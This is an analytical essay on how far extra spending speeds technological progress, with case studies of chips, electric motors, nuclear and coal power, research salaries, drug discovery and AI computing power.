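A transistor's capacitance is the amount of charge it must move for each volt, and its clock speed is how many times a second it can switch. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by 30%. Capacitance falls by 30%, voltage can fall by 30%, and clock speed can rise by about 40%. Power per transistor is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half what it was. Because the transistor also takes up about half the area, the chip can run faster without getting hotter.

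In the mid-2000s this stopped working. At very low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are switched off, so engineers could no longer keep cutting the voltage. If the voltage stays the same, power per transistor is 0.7 × 1.4, or about what it was before. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so each square millimetre would give off twice as much heat. To avoid this, manufacturers mostly stopped raising clock speeds.

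Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, ran at 0.74 megahertz. Its fastest Pentium 4, in 2004, ran at 3,800 megahertz, about 5,000 times as fast. Ten years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 4,400 megahertz, a gain of only 16%. If research effort grew at its average rate, it nearly doubled in those ten years. For clock speed, r fell from almost 4 in the first period to about 0.2 in the second, even though transistor counts kept rising.

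Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. That helps only with work that a programmer can divide into parts and run at the same time. The arithmetic behind AI models divides very well, so AI developers lost less than most users did.

The fall in cost per transistor slowed a few years later. The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing a silicon wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new manufacturing process doubles the number of transistors and makes the wafer 30% more expensive, each transistor becomes 35% cheaper. If it adds only 30% more transistors, the cost per transistor stays the same. From the early 2010s manufacturers moved closer to the second case. Their machines could no longer print the finest patterns in one exposure, so they exposed some layers two or more times, which made each wafer more expensive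 to process. Analysts disagree about whether the cost per transistor has fallen slowly since then or stood still, partly because manufacturers keep their wafer costs secret.

### Thirty years from demonstration to factory

A steady record also can't show how quickly a sudden rise in spending would work. An r of 5 fits a λ of 1 and a β of 0.2, in which case doubling research effort would immediately double the pace of progress. It fits a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.08 equally well, in which case the same doubling would immediately raise the pace by only 32%.

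The history of lithography suggests that the quick response is optimistic. A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita and colleagues at the Japanese telephone company NTT showed that they could project an image with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has less than a tenth the wavelength of the light factories relied on until recently. TSMC and Samsung began using EUV machines in volume production only around 2019.

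Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. Each mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that reaches it. After ten mirrors less than 3% is left, so the source has to be extremely bright. The method that eventually worked fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. For years the best sources produced only a small fraction of the power a factory needed, and the rest of the machine could not make up for the shortfall.

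Money was available well before the EUV machines were ready. ASML, the Dutch company that builds them, delivered its first prototypes in 2006. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung committed about €1.4 billion to ASML's research and bought almost a quarter of its shares. Volume production with the machines began about seven years later. The money may well have shortened the wait, but nobody can say by how much.

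Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a reason to expect such delays. Research consists of many tasks, and progress depends mostly on the ones that go worst. In an example where a third of the research budget is spent on machines, making those machines infinitely productive raises the pace of progress only 2.25-fold, because the remaining tasks limit overall progress. A larger budget would also have a limited effect if most of it went to tasks that were not holding progress back.

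The next version of the technology, High-NA EUV, prints finer lines by collecting light from a wider angle. The machines already exist, and Intel plans to use them from 2027 or 2028. TSMC does not plan to use them in any process it introduces through 2029. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, called them "very, very expensive", according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). In July, chief executive C.C. Wei also cited maturity and cost as considerations, according to TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026). In the October 2026 earnings call, Wei said TSMC would start using them in 2030, by which time they should be cheap enough for mass production. TSMC is waiting even though it can afford the machines now.

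### Chip manufacturing in the AI boom

Demand for AI chips has recently caused a surge in the industry's investment. SemiWiki puts TSMC's capital spending at $40 billion to $41 billion in 2025 and its original plan for 2026 at $52 billion to $56 billion. In July 2026 the company raised the plan to $60 billion to $64 billion, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In October it kept that budget but raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

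Higher spending has so far not shortened the time between chip generations. TSMC started volume production of its 7-nanometre process in 2018, 5-nanometre in 2020 and 3-nanometre at the end of 2022. (The names no longer match the size of any part of the transistor.) Production of the 2-nanometre process, N2, began in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution*. The gap between generations has grown from two years to about three. In April 2025 TSMC was already planning the next generation, A14, for 2028, and it has kept that date despite raising capital spending by half.

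The roadmap looks busier than this because TSMC now announces more variants. Tom's Hardware reports that the company will offer a new process for phones and other consumer devices every year, and one for AI and other heavy computing every two years. Some variants are very small steps. A variant of N2 due in 2028 fits only 2% to 3% more logic transistors into the same area, and a variant of A14 due in 2029 takes up 6% less area, according to TSMC (2026). A16, the first process in the new series for AI chips, has slipped from 2026 to 2027. Zhang said it would be ready in 2026 and that the date of volume production depended on customers.

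A14 will fit nearly 20% more circuitry than N2 into the same area. That figure assumes a typical mixture of logic, memory and analogue circuits, and memory has been especially hard to shrink. At 20% every two and a half years, density would take almost ten years to double, compared with two under Moore's law. If research effort still grows by about 7% a year, as it did up to 2014, r for density is now about 1. Energy efficiency is improving faster. A14 will need 25% to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, so the work done per unit of energy would double in five or six years. Operators of AI data centres, who often can't get enough electricity, may care more about that than about density.

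It is too early to conclude that the AI money can't speed up new generations. Wei said in July that developing a process such as A14, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". SemiWiki quotes similar advice from Wei to Elon Musk, who is planning a chip factory called Terafab. Building a factory takes two to three years, and reaching full output takes another one to two. On Wei's five-to-seven-year timeline, research that began in 2026 would reach customers between 2031 and 2033.

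Most of the new money also isn't going into research. TSMC plans to spend 70% to 80% of its 2026 capital budget on advanced processes, largely to make more chips with processes it has already developed. Research is part of operating expenses, which also include other costs. These expenses totaled about $3.1 billion, or 7.8% of revenue, in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $15.7 billion of capital spending. The budget has sped up construction. Wei said in October that TSMC had almost 25 building projects under way and that its second Arizona factory would start production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned.

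TSMC does not publish its cost per transistor, but some of its figures give a rough idea of it. A14 is 20% denser than N2, so it will make transistors cheaper only if its wafers cost less than 20% more to process. New processes are also expensive at first. TSMC expected N2 to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. The margin did fall in the third quarter as N2 shipments grew, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

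Buyers may not benefit even where costs fall. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter, so customers paid about $3.10 for every dollar of production cost. In the 2010s the margin was around 50%, and they paid about $2. That difference alone is enough to raise prices by half. Strong demand for AI chips helps TSMC charge this much, as the silicon shortage did for polysilicon suppliers in 2008.

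Chip designers can also get more transistors by joining several chips in one package. TSMC measures package size in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. It now produces packages of 5.5 reticles and plans 14-reticle packages for 2028, with room for about ten large computing chips and 20 stacks of memory. That is about 2.5 times the area in two years, slightly faster than Moore's law. But the customer also has to buy about 2.5 times as much silicon, so a bigger package does not make each transistor cheaper.

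## Electric motors: new money in a century-old technology

Electric motors are a harder test than solar panels or batteries, because they were mature long before electric cars attracted much investment. The German company AEG began series production of the induction motor, still the standard industrial type, in 1891. By 2010, when governments were starting to subsidise electric cars on a large scale, Hitachi alone had made 40 million induction motors, according to *A Performance Evaluation of Three-Phase Induction Electric Motors between 1945 and 2020* (de Souza, Salotti and colleagues, 2022).

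A motor has a fixed part, the stator, and a turning part, the rotor. Current in the stator's copper coils creates a rotating magnetic field that drags the rotor with it. In an induction motor, this field drives currents through metal bars in the rotor, and the currents turn the rotor into a magnet. The rotor of a permanent-magnet motor, the type in most electric cars, carries magnets instead, so it needs no current and wastes less energy as heat.

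Roughly, for a given type of motor,

power = constant × speed × field × current × volume

Here "field" is the strength of the magnetic field in the gap between rotor and stator, and "current" is the amperes flowing past each centimetre of the gap. Steel can carry only so much magnetism, which limits the field, and more current produces more heat. A smaller motor of the same power therefore needs a stronger field, better cooling, insulation that survives higher temperatures, or a faster rotor.

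### Why efficiency has little room left

De Souza and colleagues collected a São Paulo laboratory's test reports on 359 new industrial motors. The fastest type of 37-kilowatt motor turned 81.5% of its electricity into motion in 1945 and 94.5% in 2020. Losses fell by 70%, but the later motors did only 16% more work with the same electricity. Another 70% cut in losses would add about 4% more work.

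Very large motors have even less room to improve. Bjerhag's *Measuring what matters* reports that a 56-megawatt ABB motor reached 99.13% efficiency in May 2025. Drives & Controls (2026) attributes ABB's recent gains to precise manufacturing and careful optimisation rather than new materials.

Car motors have slightly more room to improve because they seldom run at their most efficient speed. *The CREATOR Project* (Schöps, Muetze and colleagues, 2026) reports that car motors with a peak efficiency above 97% typically average about 92% over a standard driving test. Raising the average to 97% would save about 5% of the energy the motor uses.

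### A century of lighter motors

Weight had much further to fall. AEG's first commercial 4.4-kilowatt motor weighed 86 kilograms per kilowatt in 1891, and its 1984 equivalent weighed 6.8. Engineers learned how iron wastes energy in a changing magnetic field and began building motors from thinner sheets, which cut their volume to roughly a third by 1901. Weight probably fell in proportion. If so, more than 40% of the total improvement, counted in doublings of power per kilogram, came in those first ten years, and weight then declined by only about 1.7% a year until 1984.

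Many of the later gains came from better materials. Varnish replaced cotton as insulation, so the same copper wire needed only 22% as much space. Ball bearings and cast-aluminium rotors also saved weight. A General Electric motor delivered 5.5 kilowatts in 1898, and by 1974 a motor with the same frame size delivered 75. The last step, from 45 to 75 kilowatts, came in 1966 along with a higher permitted operating temperature.

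Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, found that the power of electric motors per kilogram rose by 2.6% a year from 1881 to 2002, doubling about every 27 years. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) gives 2.9% a year up to 1993, but from only 13 data points.

The price data are even sparser. A 3.7-kilowatt motor cost about $900 in 1890 and $110 in 1957, while its weight fell from about 450 kilograms to 50. The price per kilogram hardly changed, so motors became cheaper mainly by using less metal. Koh and Magee found very little improvement in power per dollar over the sixty years before their study, but they combined motors with engines and turbines. They suggest that fuel efficiency, noise and emission controls raised costs, and these would apply mostly to engines.

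Motors may have kept getting cheaper during those decades. *The Cost of Manufacturing Electric Vehicle Drivetrains* (Lipman, 1999) cites census data showing that industrial motors above about 10 kilowatts cost around $40 per kilowatt in 1991 dollars. The 1957 motor cost $30 per kilowatt, or almost $150 in 1991 dollars after adjusting for consumer prices. However, it was smaller, and small motors usually cost more per kilowatt.

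The direction of progress also changed with what buyers and governments wanted. In the 1960s and 1970s, better insulation let manufacturers build motors that ran hotter and used less copper and steel. These motors were cheaper but wasted more electricity, and some North American motors of the 1980s were less efficient than those of 1944. Governments later set minimum efficiency standards, and manufacturers went back to using more metal. The motors that de Souza and colleagues studied went from 4.8 kilograms per kilowatt in the 2000s to 8.6 in 2020, so the technology would seem to have got worse if judged only by weight.

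The magnets in today's car motors came from outside the motor industry. Sumitomo, a Japanese company, developed a magnet made of neodymium, iron and boron and began selling it in 1983. Because the magnet is very strong for its size, designers could get a powerful field from a small rotor. Someone plotting motor production against cost would attribute the improvement to learning by motor makers, although they had not invented the material.

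### The electric-car years

Car motors are hard to compare with industrial ones because engineers usually quote a car motor's peak power, which it can sustain for perhaps 30 seconds, but an industrial motor's continuous power. Lipman notes that peak power can be two to four times continuous power. One motor in that report would have cost about $13 per kilowatt of peak power in mass production, or $37 per kilowatt of continuous power.

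Car motors also spin faster. A motor connected directly to a 60-hertz electricity supply can turn at most 3,600 times a minute. A car has an inverter, an electronic device that converts the battery's current to whatever frequency the motor needs, so its motor can turn 14,000 to 20,000 times a minute. By the formula above, spinning four times as fast gives four times the power from the same volume, which means part of the apparent progress in motors is progress in electronics.

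The best public cost figures come from U.S. DRIVE's *Electric Drive Technical Team Roadmap* (2024), a plan by the US Department of Energy and its partners in the car and energy industries. The last two rows of the table were calculated by multiplying figures from the roadmap.

| | On the road, about 2022 | 2025 target | 2030 target | 2035 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak power, kilowatts | 150 | 150 | 200 | 225 |
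| Cost per kilowatt | $5.00 | $2.20 | $1.65 | $1.47 |
| Kilowatts per litre | 9 | 75 | 100 | 112.5 |
| Cost of the whole motor | about $750 | $330 | $330 | about $330 |
| Volume of the whole motor, litres | 17 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The targets from 2025 to 2035 describe a motor that becomes more powerful while its cost and size stay the same. A buyer who is satisfied with 150 kilowatts would save money only if manufacturers could also make a smaller version at a lower price. The department has also raised the power level on which it bases its targets, from 55 kilowatts to 100 and then 150. If a motor's cost stays the same while its rating rises from 55 to 150 kilowatts, its cost per kilowatt falls by 63%.

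Lipman cites a 1995 estimate that permanent-magnet car motors would cost $10 to $15 per kilowatt in mature production. A drop from that range to $5 implies that costs fell about 2.5% to 4% a year, before adjusting for inflation. But the $10 to $15 figure was a forecast, and the $5 figure is extrapolated from a 2017 teardown by the bank UBS and a 2019 working paper. In a teardown, engineers take a product apart and estimate what each piece cost to make. The consultancy Munro has torn down 12 motors, from the 2014 BMW i3 to the 2020 Tesla Model Y, but the results cost $46,000, according to MarkLines' *Comparison Data of 12 Traction Motors of Major Electric Vehicles*.

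Bosch's figures suggest much faster progress. Schöps and colleagues report that the power density of its motor platform rose from 12 kilowatts per litre in 2012 to 40 in 2024, while production cost fell by two-thirds. On those figures, power density grew almost 11% a year, four times the long-run rate for motors, and cost fell about 9% a year. One company's account of its own products is weak evidence. Bosch also seems to measure volume differently from U.S. DRIVE, since its 2012 motor already beat the roadmap's figure for about 2022. That difference would not affect Bosch's growth rate, however, if the company measured both of its motors the same way.

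Better cooling probably explains some of the gain in car motors. Many manufacturers cool the motor with water flowing through its housing, a method that Schöps and colleagues think is reaching its limits. Spraying or pumping oil directly onto the hot parts raises power density by about 1.5 times, or allows a motor of the same power to be 20% to 40% smaller.

### Record prototypes and cars on sale

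YASA, a British company owned by Mercedes-Benz, has produced the most impressive results with axial-flux motors. In these motors, the magnetic field runs parallel to the axle, between flat discs, instead of crossing the gap at right angles to the axle as in an ordinary motor. The magnetic force therefore acts further from the axle and produces more torque.

In mid-2025 a prototype motor from YASA delivered 550 kilowatts from 13.1 kilograms, or 42 kilowatts per kilogram, according to E-Mobility Engineering's *YASA breaks electric motor power density record with 42kW/kg axial flux breakthrough*. Three months later another YASA prototype delivered 750 kilowatts from 12.7 kilograms, or 59 kilowatts per kilogram, according to E-Mobility Engineering's *YASA sets new electric motor benchmark with 59kW/kg axial flux prototype*. Electrek's *YASA just destroyed its own record for power density* (2025)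 calls both records unofficial.

The 40% jump in three months may overstate the progress. Electric Motor Engineering reports that YASA ran the second test on a more powerful dynamometer, the machine that measures a motor's output, so the earlier equipment may have held the first result down. The 750 kilowatts was also a short peak. 32cars.ru's *Yasa's 750 kW axial-flux motor hits 59 kW/kg, reshaping EV design* (2025) gives a continuous output of 350 to 400 kilowatts, or about 30 kilowatts per kilogram.

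Mercedes began series production of axial-flux motors in Berlin in June 2026 (Kellerhoff, 2026, *Mercedes schafft, woran viele scheiterten*). The motors go into high-performance cars, starting with a four-door AMG sports car. They deliver about 1,000 horsepower from 70 kilograms, according to the headline of Sturcz (2026), *70 kiló palacsintából ezer lóerő, avagy forradalmi villanymotor a Mercedestől*. That is about 10.5 kilowatts per kilogram, less than a fifth of the prototype's peak.

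The main difficulty with axial flux motors is making them. *Axial Flux Motor Design Solutions for Loss Reduction* (2026) lists as problems energy losses, cooling a stator squeezed between two rotors, and awkwardly shaped steel cores. Mercedes needed 98 production steps, 35 of them new to the world, according to IT之家's *奔驰启动轴向磁通电机大规模量产，首搭跑车零百加速2.1秒* (2026). In the hardest step, a machine must place the stator to within a tenth of a millimetre between two magnetic discs that pull with a force equal to the weight of about 900 kilograms.

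Electrek traces the basic design to the 1820s and reports that YASA has worked on it for 16 years. Mercedes therefore paid mainly to solve a manufacturing problem that had kept the design out of volume production.

### Did the money speed motors up?

Power density has very probably improved faster per year since electric cars attracted heavy investment. The Bosch figures support this, as does the contrast with industrial motors, which got heavier between 2000 and 2020 while car makers were demanding smaller ones. Time alone can't explain why the two kinds of motor changed in opposite directions. Whether cost also fell faster than before is less certain, because the older price record is so poor.

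Investment has also helped bring a new design, the axial-flux motor, into production, though so far only for expensive cars. It is too early to tell whether these motors will do for ordinary cars what TOPCon cells did for solar panels.

The data are too thin to estimate a learning rate, so they can't show whether each doubling of effort still brings as much as it once did. One problem is deciding which motors to count. The total number of electric cars ever made rose from a few hundred thousand in 2012 to tens of millions in 2024, or roughly eight doublings. If only their motors count, Bosch's threefold fall in cost implies a learning rate of about 13%. If all electric motors count, the boom added perhaps a fraction of one doubling to more than a century of production, and the implied rate is implausibly high.

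Hitachi's long record gives a different answer. Its first three 3.7-kilowatt motors, made in 1910, weighed 150 kilograms each, and by 2010 a motor of the same power weighed 30 kilograms. With 40 million motors made in total, that is about 7% less weight per doubling. But Hitachi started late and could learn from other companies, so its own output greatly overstates how many times the industry's experience doubled.

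Car makers had little reason to spend on motors first. At this year's average price of $104 per kilowatt-hour, a 75-kilowatt-hour battery pack costs about $7,800, roughly ten times as much as the motor. Cutting the motor's cost from $756 to the $330 target would save $426, about as much as a 5.5% fall in the price of the pack. Public research programmes are small too. The German and Austrian project that Schöps and colleagues describe will receive about 20 million euros over eight years.

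A more efficient motor can save money indirectly because it needs a smaller battery. Raising average efficiency from 92% to 97% would save about 4 kilowatt-hours of the same pack, worth about $400. That is almost as much as the full saving from the cost target, but the benefit shrinks as batteries get cheaper.

### Magnets and the cost floor

Magnets account for 20% to 30% of the cost of a permanent-magnet car motor, according to U.S. DRIVE. For a $756 motor, that is about $150 to $230. If the magnets still cost that much in a $330 motor, they would make up 46% to 69% of its cost, leaving only about $100 to $180 for copper, steel and assembly. Making more motors would not necessarily lower the cost of the magnets, because higher demand can raise the price of the rare-earth metals in them.

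Dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets from losing strength when hot, are the hardest to replace. Dysprosium often costs six to eight times as much as neodymium, and the prices of both heavy rare earths are volatile. The roadmap cites a 2021 White House estimate that China mined and refined essentially all of the world's supply of heavy rare earths like these. The roadmap also estimates that near-complete adoption of electric cars would require about ten times as much motor material as today.

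Engineers can lower this floor by using less or none of the expensive metals. Induction motors need no magnets, and the 1995 estimate that Lipman cites put their cost at $8 to $12 per kilowatt, slightly less than that of permanent-magnet motors. U.S. DRIVE expects motors without rare earths to be heavier and noisier, so a car maker that avoids the metals gives up some of the progress in power density. YASA is developing an axial-flux motor without rare earths, but *Axialflussmotor ohne Seltene Erden* (Kellerhoff, 2026) reports that its performance, efficiency and cost in large-scale production are still uncertain.

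## Why heavy spending sometimes buys little progress

Solar panels, batteries, chips and electric motors are a biased sample, because researchers study them largely because they improved. Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, found only a few clean technologies on track to meet climate targets, among them solar panels, LEDs and electric cars. Nuclear power, biomass power and carbon capture were behind. A fair test of the third premise of the argument for spending, that extra money turns into extra effective effort, has to include lagging technologies like these.

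Heavy spending can produce little progress for at least four reasons. The product may be so complex that builders learn little from one unit to the next. Its main input may never get cheaper. A bigger budget may go into higher pay and prices instead of more work. Or the same amount of research may yield less than it used to.

### Nuclear plants that cost more with experience

Nuclear power had early support. A timeline in *Diffusion of Clean Technologies* (Dugoua and Noailly, 2026) shows that it went from prototype to 1% of a country's electricity within 20 years, while solar panels took about 55.

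American reactors nevertheless became steadily more expensive. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined the construction costs of 107 plants, excluding interest on loans. They estimated a learning rate of −115%, which means that cost per kilowatt rose about 2.15-fold with each doubling of total capacity. Published projections assume that it falls by 1% to 10%. Among the four designs that American utilities built most, the first plant was the cheapest in three cases and one of the cheapest in the fourth, although planners expect repeat plants of a design to cost less than the first.

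Sahal showed that costs rising for any reason will follow an experience curve if capacity is also growing. Safety rules tightened while reactor costs were rising, so a learning rate of −115% does not mean that building reactors made them more expensive.

Eash-Gates and colleagues compared 61 cost items for one Westinghouse nuclear reactor design in 1976 and 1987. Support work such as engineering, site supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the cost increase. Engineers kept revising designs during construction to meet new rules, so crews had to redo work. In interviews from the period, skilled workers described losing 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly to waiting for materials, tools or another crew. At two recent projects, in Georgia and South Carolina, crews placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume. The owners of the South Carolina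 project spent $9 billion and abandoned it in 2017, before it had generated any electricity.

Some of the money did buy safety. Westinghouse's newer reactor relies on natural air flow for cooling in an emergency, so it depends less on its operators, but this design needs a steel containment shell five times as thick as the old one. Cost per kilowatt includes the extra steel but doesn't measure the added safety.

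Malhotra and Schmidt explain the difference between reactors and solar panels by sorting technologies on two scales:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design complexity | Solar panel, LED | Wind turbine, car | Nuclear plant, large gas plant |
| Need for customisation | Solar panel | Rooftop solar system | Insulation for an existing building |

In *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt told Roberts that a technology is complex if changing one component means having to change others. A phone can take a bigger battery with no other change, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall over. Engineers can't fully simulate a very complex product, so they must build it to find out what goes wrong, then wait for the next plant to try a remedy. Customisation slows learning because much of what builders learn at one site is useless at the next, according to IIT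 Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination* (2020).

A product can also be too simple to improve much. Schmidt's example is a stone axe, which takes perhaps five steps to make. A solar panel takes hundreds, and a factory can adjust any of them while the line is running. By Clancy's account, a manufacturer would want many steps that depend little on one another.

This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Malhotra and Schmidt applied it to technologies whose learning rates other researchers had published, and they ask for more systematic ways of measuring both traits. Small size may also matter. Wilson (2023) argues in *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation* that small, cheap units have higher learning rates than large ones, and small products also tend to be simple and standardised. Fusion power will provide a test, because Lingxi Tang and colleagues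 at ETH Zurich have predicted its learning rate from the plants' characteristics. They expect 2% to 8%, while existing projections assume 8% to 20% (IET, *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*).

*Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) lists six countries where nuclear costs rose with experience and names South Korea as an exception. The pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute's *Apples to Apples to Atoms* attributes America's nuclear costs to how the country built its reactors, with dozens of utilities hiring dozens of construction firms under changing rules. In South Korea one utility designed, built and ran all the plants, often with four to eight reactors on a site.

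In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report that China halved its reactor construction costs by the early 2000s and has kept them roughly stable since. They credit mainly the switch from imported to Chinese parts, some of which cost half as much, along with stable regulation. A country can make that switch only once, though, and China built most of its 58 reactors while costs were flat, so its learning rate over that period was close to zero. New safety features added after the 2011 Fukushima accident may have hidden some learning, and independent cost data from China are scarce. Good management seems able to stop reactor costs from rising, but nobody has yet made them fall the way solar panel costs have.

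### Coal power and the price of coal

Coal plants did improve enormously for most of a century. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, by McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, breaks down the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. In simplified form, their model is

cost per kilowatt-hour = (coal + transport) / (energy in the coal × efficiency) + yearly payment for the plant / yearly output + running costs

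Between 1902 and 1970 the cost of coal-fired electricity fell by 90% after inflation, from about 30 cents to 3. Higher efficiency accounted for 55% of the drop. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity, and by the 1960s the average plant turned about a third. Another 26% of the drop came from running plants for more of the year.

Average efficiency then stayed at 32% to 34% until the end of the study. Raising it to 43% would cut fuel cost by only 23%. The cost of building a plant doubled between 1970 and 1987, partly because new laws required pollution controls. Total cost rose by 57% between 1970 and 2006.

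McNerney and colleagues argue that the lack of a long-run trend in the price of coal is to be expected, because coal is a traded raw material. If everyone could foresee a steady fall in the price, traders would sell coal now, and the price would drop at once instead of gradually. In their statistical tests, they could not rule out that the price follows a random walk, in which past movements don't help predict the next one.

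From the mid-1980s, fuel and plant construction each made up a little under half of the total cost of coal-fired electricity. Even if plants had cost nothing to build, the electricity would still have cost more than half as much. McNerney and colleagues call this remaining cost a fluctuating floor, because it moves with the coal price.

Purified silicon also became very expensive for a time, but most of its cost comes from processing, which manufacturers can improve. Batteries are more like coal in this respect, as the 2022 rise in lithium prices showed, though lithium makes up a much smaller share of their price.

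### Paying more for the same scientists

Most research spending is on salaries, and training a scientist takes years. Goolsbee (1998) argues in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that a significant part of any increase in government research funding therefore goes to higher pay.

The size of the effect depends on how readily people enter the field. Suppose the number of researchers rises by e percent when pay rises by 1%. Multiplying spending by S then multiplies the number of researchers by

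S^(e / (1 + e))

If e is 0.5, doubling the budget increases the number of researchers by only 26% and their pay by 59%. If e is 3, it increases the number of researchers by 68% and their pay by 19%.

Goolsbee used American survey data on scientists' pay from 1968 to 1994, when much federal research money went to defence. Higher government spending raised the pay of physicists and aeronautical engineers in particular. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no similar raise. This makes a general rise in pay a less likely explanation for the result.

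Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, a programme that appears to buy 100 extra hours of research buys only 67 to 77. Companies without government money also have to pay the higher salaries that the funding brings about, so they may do less research of their own.

ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) disputes that public money displaces private research, citing a World Bank paper in which government funding significantly raised total research investment. But higher salaries also raise research spending, so an increase in spending doesn't necessarily mean more research was done. Bloom and colleagues' chip estimates have a milder version of this problem. If chip engineers' pay rose faster than other graduates' pay, the estimates overstate the growth in effort and understate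 r.

Higher pay can eventually attract more people into research, but training a researcher takes much longer than the roughly two years silicon makers needed to build new plants during the solar boom. Sudden increases in spending are therefore especially wasteful. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (Romer, 2001) considers paying to train scientists as an alternative to paying for more research. According to SSTI's piece of the same name, Romer thinks governments must increase the number of scientists instead of raising the cost of the existing ones. The same problem applies to the chips and electricity that AI developers are now competing for.

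### Drug discovery

Drug companies have hired many more researchers and still found it harder to produce new medicines. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues counted the new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2010, an 80-fold fall. They called this pattern Eroom's law, a term that Soft Machines also applies to chips.

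Rising pay explains only a small part of why drug research spending has grown faster than approvals. Bloom and colleagues adjusted for salaries and found that research effort rose about ninefold between 1970 and the mid-2010s, while the number of drugs approved per year did not quite double. On those figures, approvals rose about 20% for each doubling of effort.

Scannell and colleagues suggested several causes. A new drug has to be better than existing ones, which stay on the market and become very cheap once their patents expire. New chips compete much less with old ones, because customers keep finding uses for more computing. Regulators ask for more evidence after each safety failure and seldom relax the rules afterwards, so trials get larger. Companies tended to respond to disappointing results by adding staff, and they came to rely on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single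 biological target, which may predict a drug's effect on patients less well than older methods did.

Approvals are a crude measure of progress, because a cure and a slight improvement count equally. Approvals per dollar also stopped falling around 2010 and then recovered somewhat, helped by drugs for cancers and rare diseases that need smaller trials, but they did not return to their earlier level. A field can yield fewer discoveries per dollar and still be a good investment. ITIF quotes a review by Cockburn and Henderson, who found a convincing case for high returns to public research in the life sciences.

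### Building too much

Money can also buy far more of a working technology than anyone needs. Li (2026), an economist at the US Federal Reserve, writes in the note *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?* that the canal and railway booms of the nineteenth century both ended with large overcapacity. The internet boom of the 1990s left "dark fiber", optical cable that carried no traffic.

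Li argues that sensible investors can produce such a boom. In the model, a new technology multiplies productivity by a factor A that nobody knows in advance. The economy gets the full benefit only after firms have installed enough new equipment, and a larger A requires more of it. Until then, output rises in proportion to capital, so 10% more capital brings 10% more output. Investors can therefore infer from good results only that A is larger than the values they have tested so far. They learn its true size when new equipment brings in less than they expected, and by then they have built too much.

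Whether investment speeds up depends on what investors believed at the start. If they thought a huge A was quite possible, each year without disappointment makes them more optimistic, and they invest faster. In one numerical example, the boom lasts nine years before it overshoots.

American investment in equipment and intellectual property, including software, reached 11.5% of GDP in 2000. It was only slightly lower in the first quarter of 2026, after rising by 0.8 percentage points since 2024, largely because of AI. Li thinks a lasting AI boom could end in overinvestment but doesn't conclude that anyone should curb it in advance.

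Excess capacity can benefit people who did not pay for it. Dugoua and Noailly report that China's surplus solar factories have made panels more affordable in regions such as Africa. But factories that sit idle do not add to an industry's production experience.

### When a flood of money works

Heavy investment has worked best where four conditions held:

- **A modular product.** Solar factories make millions of identical panels and can try a change on the next batch. Reactor builders have to wait for the next plant.
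- **Many routes to improvement.** Battery makers could still change the cathode and enlarge their factories after graphite neared its limit. Coal plants depended mainly on efficiency and longer running hours, and both levelled off.
- **Inputs whose supply can expand.** Silicon makers ended the shortage of 2008 by building new plants. The supply of physicists and aeronautical engineers grew too slowly to keep defence spending from raising their pay.
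- **Demand that keeps growing.** Solar shipments grew fast enough to double the cumulative total ten times in 22 years, but they levelled off in 2025.

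## AI computing power: how far money can raise it

AI chips meet two of the conditions under which heavy investment has worked best. Factories make millions of identical chips, and designers can improve the circuits, memory or packaging with each generation. It is less clear whether the supply of inputs can keep growing, because AI developers already buy most of the world's fastest memory and compete for scarce power connections. Demand for the chips depends on how much revenue AI brings in.

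### Dollars and computation per dollar

The computing power a developer buys equals its spending multiplied by the computation it gets per dollar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates the growth of both in *Trends in AI* (2026). The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so the estimates roughly agree, although they cover different periods. Measured in doublings, increased spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth.

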